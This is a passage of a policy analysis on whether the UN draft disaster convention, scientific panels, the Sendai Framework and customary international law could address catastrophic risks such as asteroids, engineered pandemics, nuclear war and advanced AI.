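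Under Article 9, each state "shall reduce the risk of disasters by taking appropriate measures", such as passing laws, assessing risks, collecting data on losses and running early warning systems. In *From commitment to negotiation*, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) stresses that this is an obligation of conduct, which means a state must make an effort that fits its means but does not break the treaty merely because a disaster happens. The ozone convention of 1985 also required "appropriate measures" and defined them just as vaguely.

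The table tests the draft on four hazards.

| Hazard | Is it a "disaster"? | What Article 9 could require | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Yes | Warning systems, evacuation plans, food stocks | No state has to attempt a deflection |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, after a leak or a terrorist attack | Laboratory rules, disease surveillance, spare hospital capacity | A state could choose hospitals and leave its laboratories alone |
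| AI accident | Yes, if it kills many people or cuts off essential services | Safety rules for developers, backup power and water | A loss of control that has not yet done any damage may not count |
| Nuclear war | Only in part | Food reserves for a nuclear winter | The law of armed conflict comes first, and many states want to exclude war altogether |

Nuclear war is the most complicated case. Under Article 18, the draft does not apply to the extent that the law of armed conflict governs the response to a disaster. If smoke from a nuclear war between two countries ruined harvests in a third, the convention could apply to the resulting famine, because the law of armed conflict would have little bearing on food aid there. But China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would exclude both armed conflict and "situations related to armed conflict", and the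 second phrase would probably exclude the famine too. China notes that Russia, the United States, India, Israel and many others had earlier favoured leaving out armed conflict. ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of armed conflict, also wants each situation to come under whichever body of law suits it best.

The definition could also become harder to apply to AI. China complains that the draft does not specify who decides whether a society is "seriously" disrupted, and that it does not rule out political and economic crises, which the Commission did not mean to include. A gradual loss of control over AI might look like a political or economic crisis for years.

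Article 9 also does not clearly oblige a government to reduce the dangers it creates for people abroad. This hardly matters for floods, but most of the people whom a pathogen laboratory or an AI company could harm live in other countries. A government could argue that it had complied by protecting its own population.

Most of the other articles deal with aid. A state must seek outside help if a disaster clearly exceeds its own capacity, and it may not refuse help arbitrarily. These rules work only if someone else can help. That is usually the case after an earthquake, but in a volcanic or nuclear winter nearly every country would be short of food at the same time.

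### What it would take to make it a thin cross-hazard treaty

The draft's 18 articles do not create a conference of the parties, a secretariat or a scientific body, and they do not require reports. A government would not have to share the results of its risk assessment under Article 9. The draft also does not provide for protocols, so at present it is an ordinary treaty rather than a framework convention. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) has asked states to add arrangements for monitoring and implementation.

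A few amendments would change this. Article 9 could require risk assessments to include rare hazards capable of causing a global catastrophe, and a new article could set up a conference to receive the assessments and adopt protocols. States that missed the May deadline can still propose amendments directly to the negotiating conference. A single government could do this, whereas Wilson's or Kohler's treaty would need a separate negotiation.

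Small states can take part. In late April, Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific needs disaster displacement included in treaty* (2026) complained that Pacific governments had not yet made formal proposals. The UN's list of submissions now includes one from Fiji on behalf of the Pacific's small island states.

Getting an amendment accepted is harder. Disasters caused almost 70 per cent of the 65.8 million internal displacements recorded in 2024, yet Devpolicy Blog points out that the draft mentions displacement only in its definition, and that some proposals would delete even this. Nuclear winter will be hard to add to a text that barely mentions so common a consequence. The treaty's supporters may also be wary of anything that could delay it, because they want faster relief after ordinary disasters and could lose it in a quarrel over AI or nuclear weapons. An amendment that referred to extreme hazards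 in general, and left the list to a later conference, would be less risky.

### Who supports it and who resists

The campaign for the treaty focuses on disaster relief. Crónica's *Cruz Roja y astronautas exigen pacto global para personas ante catástrofes naturales* (2026) reports on an appeal by the IFRC and a group of astronauts during the week of the preparatory committee. Dylan Winder, the IFRC's representative, said that treaties protect astronauts in distress, but that no comprehensive global treaty helps countries cut red tape and coordinate foreign aid after a flood. He said that natural disasters had affected more than 110 million people in the previous year. The United Kingdom has also welcomed the process and offered amendments.

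Most of the resistance concerns sovereignty. China calls the decision to negotiate a positive one, but it would:

- turn the duty to seek outside help into an option, and let the affected state judge whether it needs any
- delete the rule against refusing help arbitrarily
- drop the duty to cooperate with the Red Cross and other non-state groups
- define an affected state by its own territory alone, and not by other territory under its control.

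The last change is meant for disputed territory, where two governments could each claim to be the affected state and disagree about letting aid workers in. China also argues that heavier obligations would make states more reluctant to join.

Many other states have objections too. China's submission cites Iran and Algeria, which found the word "arbitrarily" too subjective or too vague, and Russia, which thought the rule expressed a moral and political duty, not a legal one. Even the United Kingdom had doubted that anyone could easily tell when a refusal was arbitrary. Israel suggested replacing "shall" with "should" in seven articles. Brazil's *Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2025) would add that disaster aid may never justify intervention in a state's domestic affairs.

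Article 9, which contains the duty to reduce risk, is not one of Israel's seven articles, and China proposes no change to it. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build on that duty. But governments may have left it alone only because they do not expect such a loose duty to require much of them. If so, they would reconsider it once somebody tried to tighten it.

The American position is less clear. In a statement to the legal committee, the United States thanked the Commission for advancing the discussion and said that it would give disaster aid when this "aligns with our national interest". It then submitted its amendments late. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia and India, are not on the list of governments that have submitted amendments.

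### The forums that Wilson and Baum compared

In 2013 Wilson and Baum reviewed the forums where states might negotiate a treaty on dangerous technologies. Several of their judgements still hold, but not all.

| Forum | Wilson and Baum's view in 2013 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties, but only states and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda | It has produced treaties on cybercrime and the high seas, and launched the disaster convention |
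| Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) | Open to thousands of campaign groups, but not a major maker of treaties | Little; groups accredited to it can attend the disaster conference |
| WHO | Plausible but unlikely: one treaty to its name, little money, a mandate limited to health | A second treaty, not yet in force; the United States has left |
| UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency | Excellent for discussion, but prefers non-binding texts | It adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, which is not binding |
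| OECD | Expert and influential, but with only 34 members | It had 38 members by 2021 |
| UN Environment Programme | Experienced with treaties, but pathogens and AI seem to fall outside its mandate | A mercury treaty in 2013; talks on plastics ended without a text in August 2025 |
| A new body | Perhaps the best option: study the technologies first, then draft a treaty | The Assembly agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, with no mandate to draft a treaty |

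The General Assembly now looks like the best of these forums for a treaty on all hazards. It is the only one whose mandate clearly extends to asteroids, pathogens, weapons and AI together, and its recent record is better than Wilson and Baum might have expected. The high seas treaty, which protects marine life beyond national waters, took effect on 17 January 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). But that treaty took nearly two decades of talks, much like the disaster convention.

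The case for a new body is weaker than it was. Wilson and Baum offered the UN Forum on Forests as a model because ECOSOC had created it and it aimed for a legal framework for forests, but there is still no global forest treaty. Their other model, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, is more encouraging. This network of governments and campaign groups drafted what became the treaty on trade in endangered species.

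Voting rules probably matter more than the choice of organisation. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose parties work by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not agree that it would be binding. A month earlier, 163 states in a committee of the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, had called for negotiations. The Assembly voted to start talks on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers stayed away. So a vote can start negotiations that powerful states oppose, but it cannot make those states join the treaty.

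Nuclear risk would be a problem in any forum. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement after its president tried four versions of a final text, according to the UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

### Treaty fatigue

Wilson and Baum warned that states were suffering from "treaty fatigue". Some developing countries could not afford to administer more treaties, while some developed ones disliked international law or did not want to spend more on it.

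The first problem is real and has probably got worse. UN bodies are also short of money. UN Transcripts' *Sixth Committee, 40th plenary meeting* (2026) records that the disaster working group gave up two afternoons in April because the UN was cutting meetings by 10 per cent. A single treaty on many hazards would help, since a small foreign ministry could send one delegation and write one report instead of perhaps five.

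A thin treaty would not win over governments that object on principle. In August 2026 the parties to the UN convention on desertification tried for a second time to agree on a framework for drought. It would have helped each country draw up a drought plan, share data and set up early warning, and would have included a way to raise money. Apart from the money, the framework was very nearly a thin treaty for one hazard. Down To Earth's *Combat desertification COP17* (2026) reports that a small group led by the United States blocked it, citing sovereignty, budgets and bureaucracy. The United States considered drought a domestic, bilateral or regional matter, and rejected both binding and voluntary versions.

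Leaving out the funding might have removed one of these objections, but it would also have removed the main attraction for the countries that most need help with their plans. A minimal treaty on catastrophic risk would face the same trade-off.

Wilson and Baum thought it might take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe to overcome the fatigue. A visible threat is evidently not always enough, since the drought talks failed during a year of historic drought in Europe. The parties could agree only to put the subject on the agenda of every future meeting.

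## What could be done without a new treaty

Governments that refuse to negotiate another treaty can still commission reports, set up expert panels, rehearse for disasters and make an official responsible for extreme risks. Years of talks on a thin convention would be hard to justify unless it offered more than these measures.

### Measures that diplomats could take now

Six researchers wrote the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) after Finland's foreign ministry funded them to look for practical steps. They gathered 107 ideas, removed the vague and repetitive ones, and scored the rest for difficulty, likely value and the resources already going into them. The three they kept were rules for research on solar geoengineering, international planning for engineered pandemics, and a general effort to make diplomats take existential risk seriously. A treaty on extreme climate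 change was among the last 17 ideas, but the team turned it into the geoengineering proposal.

The pandemic plan is the most concrete proposal. Most existing exercises were national or regional and assumed a natural disease. The researchers wanted health agencies, police and the parties to the biological weapons ban to rehearse together for a pathogen designed to defeat the usual countermeasures. They could begin with a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through what each would do. After a smallpox exercise exposed poor preparation in the United States, the government bought enough vaccine for every citizen. However, countries would have to reveal what their defences can do, so thorough planning may be possible only among close allies, which would probably exclude the governments that most distrust one another's laboratories.

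For the third recommendation, the Global Priorities Project considered five measures.

| Measure | What it might achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly declaration | Teaches the diplomats who negotiate it; gives later talks something to cite | Most states would carry on as before |
| Reports | Spread knowledge and improve the proposed remedies | Many end up unread |
| Training courses | Reach officials who can act | Slow, and may barely change what officials do |
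| Representative for future generations | Gives someone the job of objecting to long-term harm | Others may ignore a weak one, or stop thinking about the future themselves |
| UN office for existential risk | Coordinates agencies; raises the alarm about a new danger | Needs steady money and a state to champion it; agencies may fight over territory |

The researchers admitted that the UN could adopt all five and change nothing. They still thought the effort worthwhile, partly because a single senior official who took up the cause might achieve a great deal. Governments have eventually paid attention to most big dangers, but often only after a shock. Agreement on even a narrow subject can take years. A state first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the resulting protocol took effect 12 years later.

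The team advised against a more ambitious proposal to make it a crime against humanity to recklessly expose the world to extinction. States would have to amend the statute of the International Criminal Court, which several of the countries that matter most have never joined.

Evidence on the fourth measure, appointing officials to speak for future generations, is limited. Day credits such officials in Wales and New Zealand with real success, but the Global Priorities Project found little evidence on whether these posts work. Few countries have tried them, and those that have are unusual in other ways.

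### A scientific panel for catastrophic risks

At the UN consultations that Day attended, people very often called for an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for existential risks. In 2023, R. Daniel Bressler and Jeff Alstott developed a version called the International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks. It would cover only dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation worldwide, which is a stricter threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

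Volunteer experts would review published research rather than do their own. One working group might cover individual hazards, such as pathogens and volcanoes, while another covered shared problems, such as forecasting rare events. Every report on a hazard would have the same structure so that governments could compare them. Unlike the IPCC, the panel would not have to seek consensus, so it could report disagreements among experts and describe outcomes that most of them thought unlikely.

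Each country would have one delegate, and 90 per cent of delegates would have to endorse any policy recommendation. If all 193 UN members took part, 20 of them could block a recommendation. That is a high bar, but under consensus a single government could block it.

Critics object that the IPCC has not driven climate policy, even though it developed when governments were unusually willing to cooperate. The Global Challenges Foundation judges that national pledges are still far below what the science indicates is needed. Critics also fear that an international expert body would make catastrophic risk a partisan issue, as climate change has become. Defenders reply that the IPCC did not make climate change partisan and has made the basic facts much harder to deny. They add that a similar panel on biodiversity, set up in 2012, has caused little controversy, though perhaps only because few voters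 care about the subject.

The American withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026 shows that the second fear is reasonable. The first complaint is based on too high an expectation of what a panel can do, since the main obstacle to cutting emissions is the cost, and a convention's scientific committee would face the same obstacle. For some other hazards, ignorance is a larger part of the problem. Nobody knows how much smoke a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere, for example, and a better estimate could change what governments store and plant.

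The UN has a new panel on AI, and in December 2024 the General Assembly decided to create one on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. A general panel would therefore be most useful for comparing hazards and for covering those that have no panel of their own.

### What the UN has done since 2021

In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that the UN publish a report on global risks every five years. He also wanted authority to convene an "emergency platform" when a shock hit many countries at once. The platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies only for as long as the crisis required. Day thought this quite feasible, but noted in early 2024 that governments found even this contentious.

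In September 2024, governments adopted the Pact for the Future and a declaration on future generations, neither of which is binding. In the pact, they asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within his existing authority, but they did not set up an emergency platform.

The risk report, published in July 2025, drew on a survey of more than 1,100 people. It therefore records what informed people worry about, whereas a scientific panel would examine the evidence on each hazard.

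Governments will not formally review the pact until 2028, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will inherit both ideas while the UN is cutting its meetings and staff, and no treaty obliges anyone to continue either idea.

**The Sendai Framework.** This 2015 agreement applies to large and infrequent disasters as well as small ones, including those that people cause. But the Global Priorities Project pointed out that it does not discuss existential risks, and its targets give governments little reason to consider them. One target is a lower average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. A country could meet it by using better flood warnings to cut annual deaths from 1.0 to 0.9 per 100,000 people. A catastrophe at the 10 per cent threshold would kill 10,000 per 100,000, but a government with no plans for one could still meet the target if none occurred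 during the period.

The Sendai Framework expires in 2030, so governments will soon have to decide what replaces it. They could add a target for the number of countries with a tested plan for a catastrophe such as two years of failed harvests. Governments already report voluntarily on the existing targets, so this would need neither a new reporting system nor ratification, and it may be the easiest option available.

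### Duties that states may already have

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave a unanimous opinion on what states must do about climate change. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) explains that such opinions are not binding but often clarify binding law. Some of that law is customary and so still applies to the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement.

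The court identifies two duties under customary international law: to prevent significant harm to the environment, and to cooperate in protecting it. The first is an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to use all the means at its disposal. These include regulating private companies, assessing the risks of what it permits and, in some cases, notifying and consulting other countries. A state may not disregard a plausible danger because the science is uncertain, and it must do more as the harm becomes more likely or more serious.

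These duties closely resemble those of a minimal treaty, but the court accepted that customary law does not specify what an assessment must contain. Customary law also sets no reporting dates and makes no one responsible for reading the results.

The duty to cooperate requires states to make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. The court added that the two duties provide a standard for judging whether existing treaties are still adequate or states need new ones.

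This reasoning is harder to apply outside climate change. The court set a stringent standard because the danger to the climate is "indisputably established", which is not true of a catastrophe caused by AI. Both duties also concern the environment, and a virus that killed only people might do little harm to the environment. A state harmed by a leak from a foreign laboratory could turn to an older rule, from a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. It would then have to prove what the foreign government knew.

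In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from precaution, which they regard as a general principle of international law covering health and dangerous technology as well as the environment. They acknowledge contrary views, including a 2006 World Trade Organization panel's remark that no international court had authoritatively recognised such a principle. Like Wilson, they would also like the principle to require developers to prove that their systems are safe, but they concede that this reading lacks enough international support.

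The court's opinion came out four months after the article and supports its argument only in part. The judges used precaution to interpret other duties and said that it was not a separate obligation under the climate treaties. Precaution may therefore be more useful as a defense, which a government could cite if it restricted a risky AI product and another country complained to a trade tribunal.

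The right to life provides a stronger legal basis. Human rights bodies have held that governments must protect people from foreseeable threats, including natural disasters and dangerous activities such as a waste site or reservoir close to homes. A government must keep assessing the danger, and must license and supervise the activity even if a private company runs it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden see no reason to treat AI differently.

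Those cases involved known, local dangers, though. The closest the article comes to a distant threat is a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee did not find a breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government accused of neglecting AI could also argue that it still had time to act.

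Enforcement is also weak. The article recommends human rights law partly because it has bodies that hear complaints, but individuals cannot bring complaints to the committee against the two leading AI powers. The United States has not accepted its complaints procedure, and China has not ratified the underlying covenant. Foster notes that any state may invoke a breach of the customary climate duties, but that state would still need a court with jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in general.

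The table gives a rough judgement of how far each argument reaches.

| Hazard | Duty to prevent environmental harm | Right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Strong, because it acts directly on the climate | Applies if it endangers food or water |
| Engineered pathogen | Uncertain if it harms only people | Strong: a laboratory is a dangerous activity that the state can license |
| Advanced AI | Weak unless the environment suffers | Plausible, but experts dispute the threat |
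| Nuclear war | Relevant to nuclear winter, but the law of armed conflict complicates it | The Human Rights Committee considers use of the weapons incompatible with it; nuclear powers disagree |
| Asteroid or eruption | None, because no state causes the event | A duty to warn and prepare the state's own people |

### What a convention would add

A treaty could settle what general law leaves open, such as which hazards an assessment must cover, when it is due and who reviews it. It could also affect how states that do not join are judged. The court said that a state which fully complies with the climate treaties is probably meeting most of its customary duties, while one that neither joins nor cooperates in an equivalent way must show that its policies meet those duties. There is no comparable standard for AI. A thin convention could begin to provide one, although a list of procedures would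 do little to define how safe a system had to be.

A treaty would also be somewhat harder to abandon than a panel, because withdrawal usually takes effect only after a notice period. Compulsory payments into a fund, access for foreign inspectors, and majority decisions that bind the minority all depend on consent that no declaration or panel can replace. But most of these commitments would belong in protocols, so a thin convention would not supply them by itself.

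The other measures are faster. States created the IPCC in 1988 and had its first assessment in 1990, four years before the climate convention entered into force. A panel on catastrophic risks could likewise prepare common scenarios before treaty talks began. Governments could use these in pandemic exercises and in a new Sendai target, even if the talks failed.
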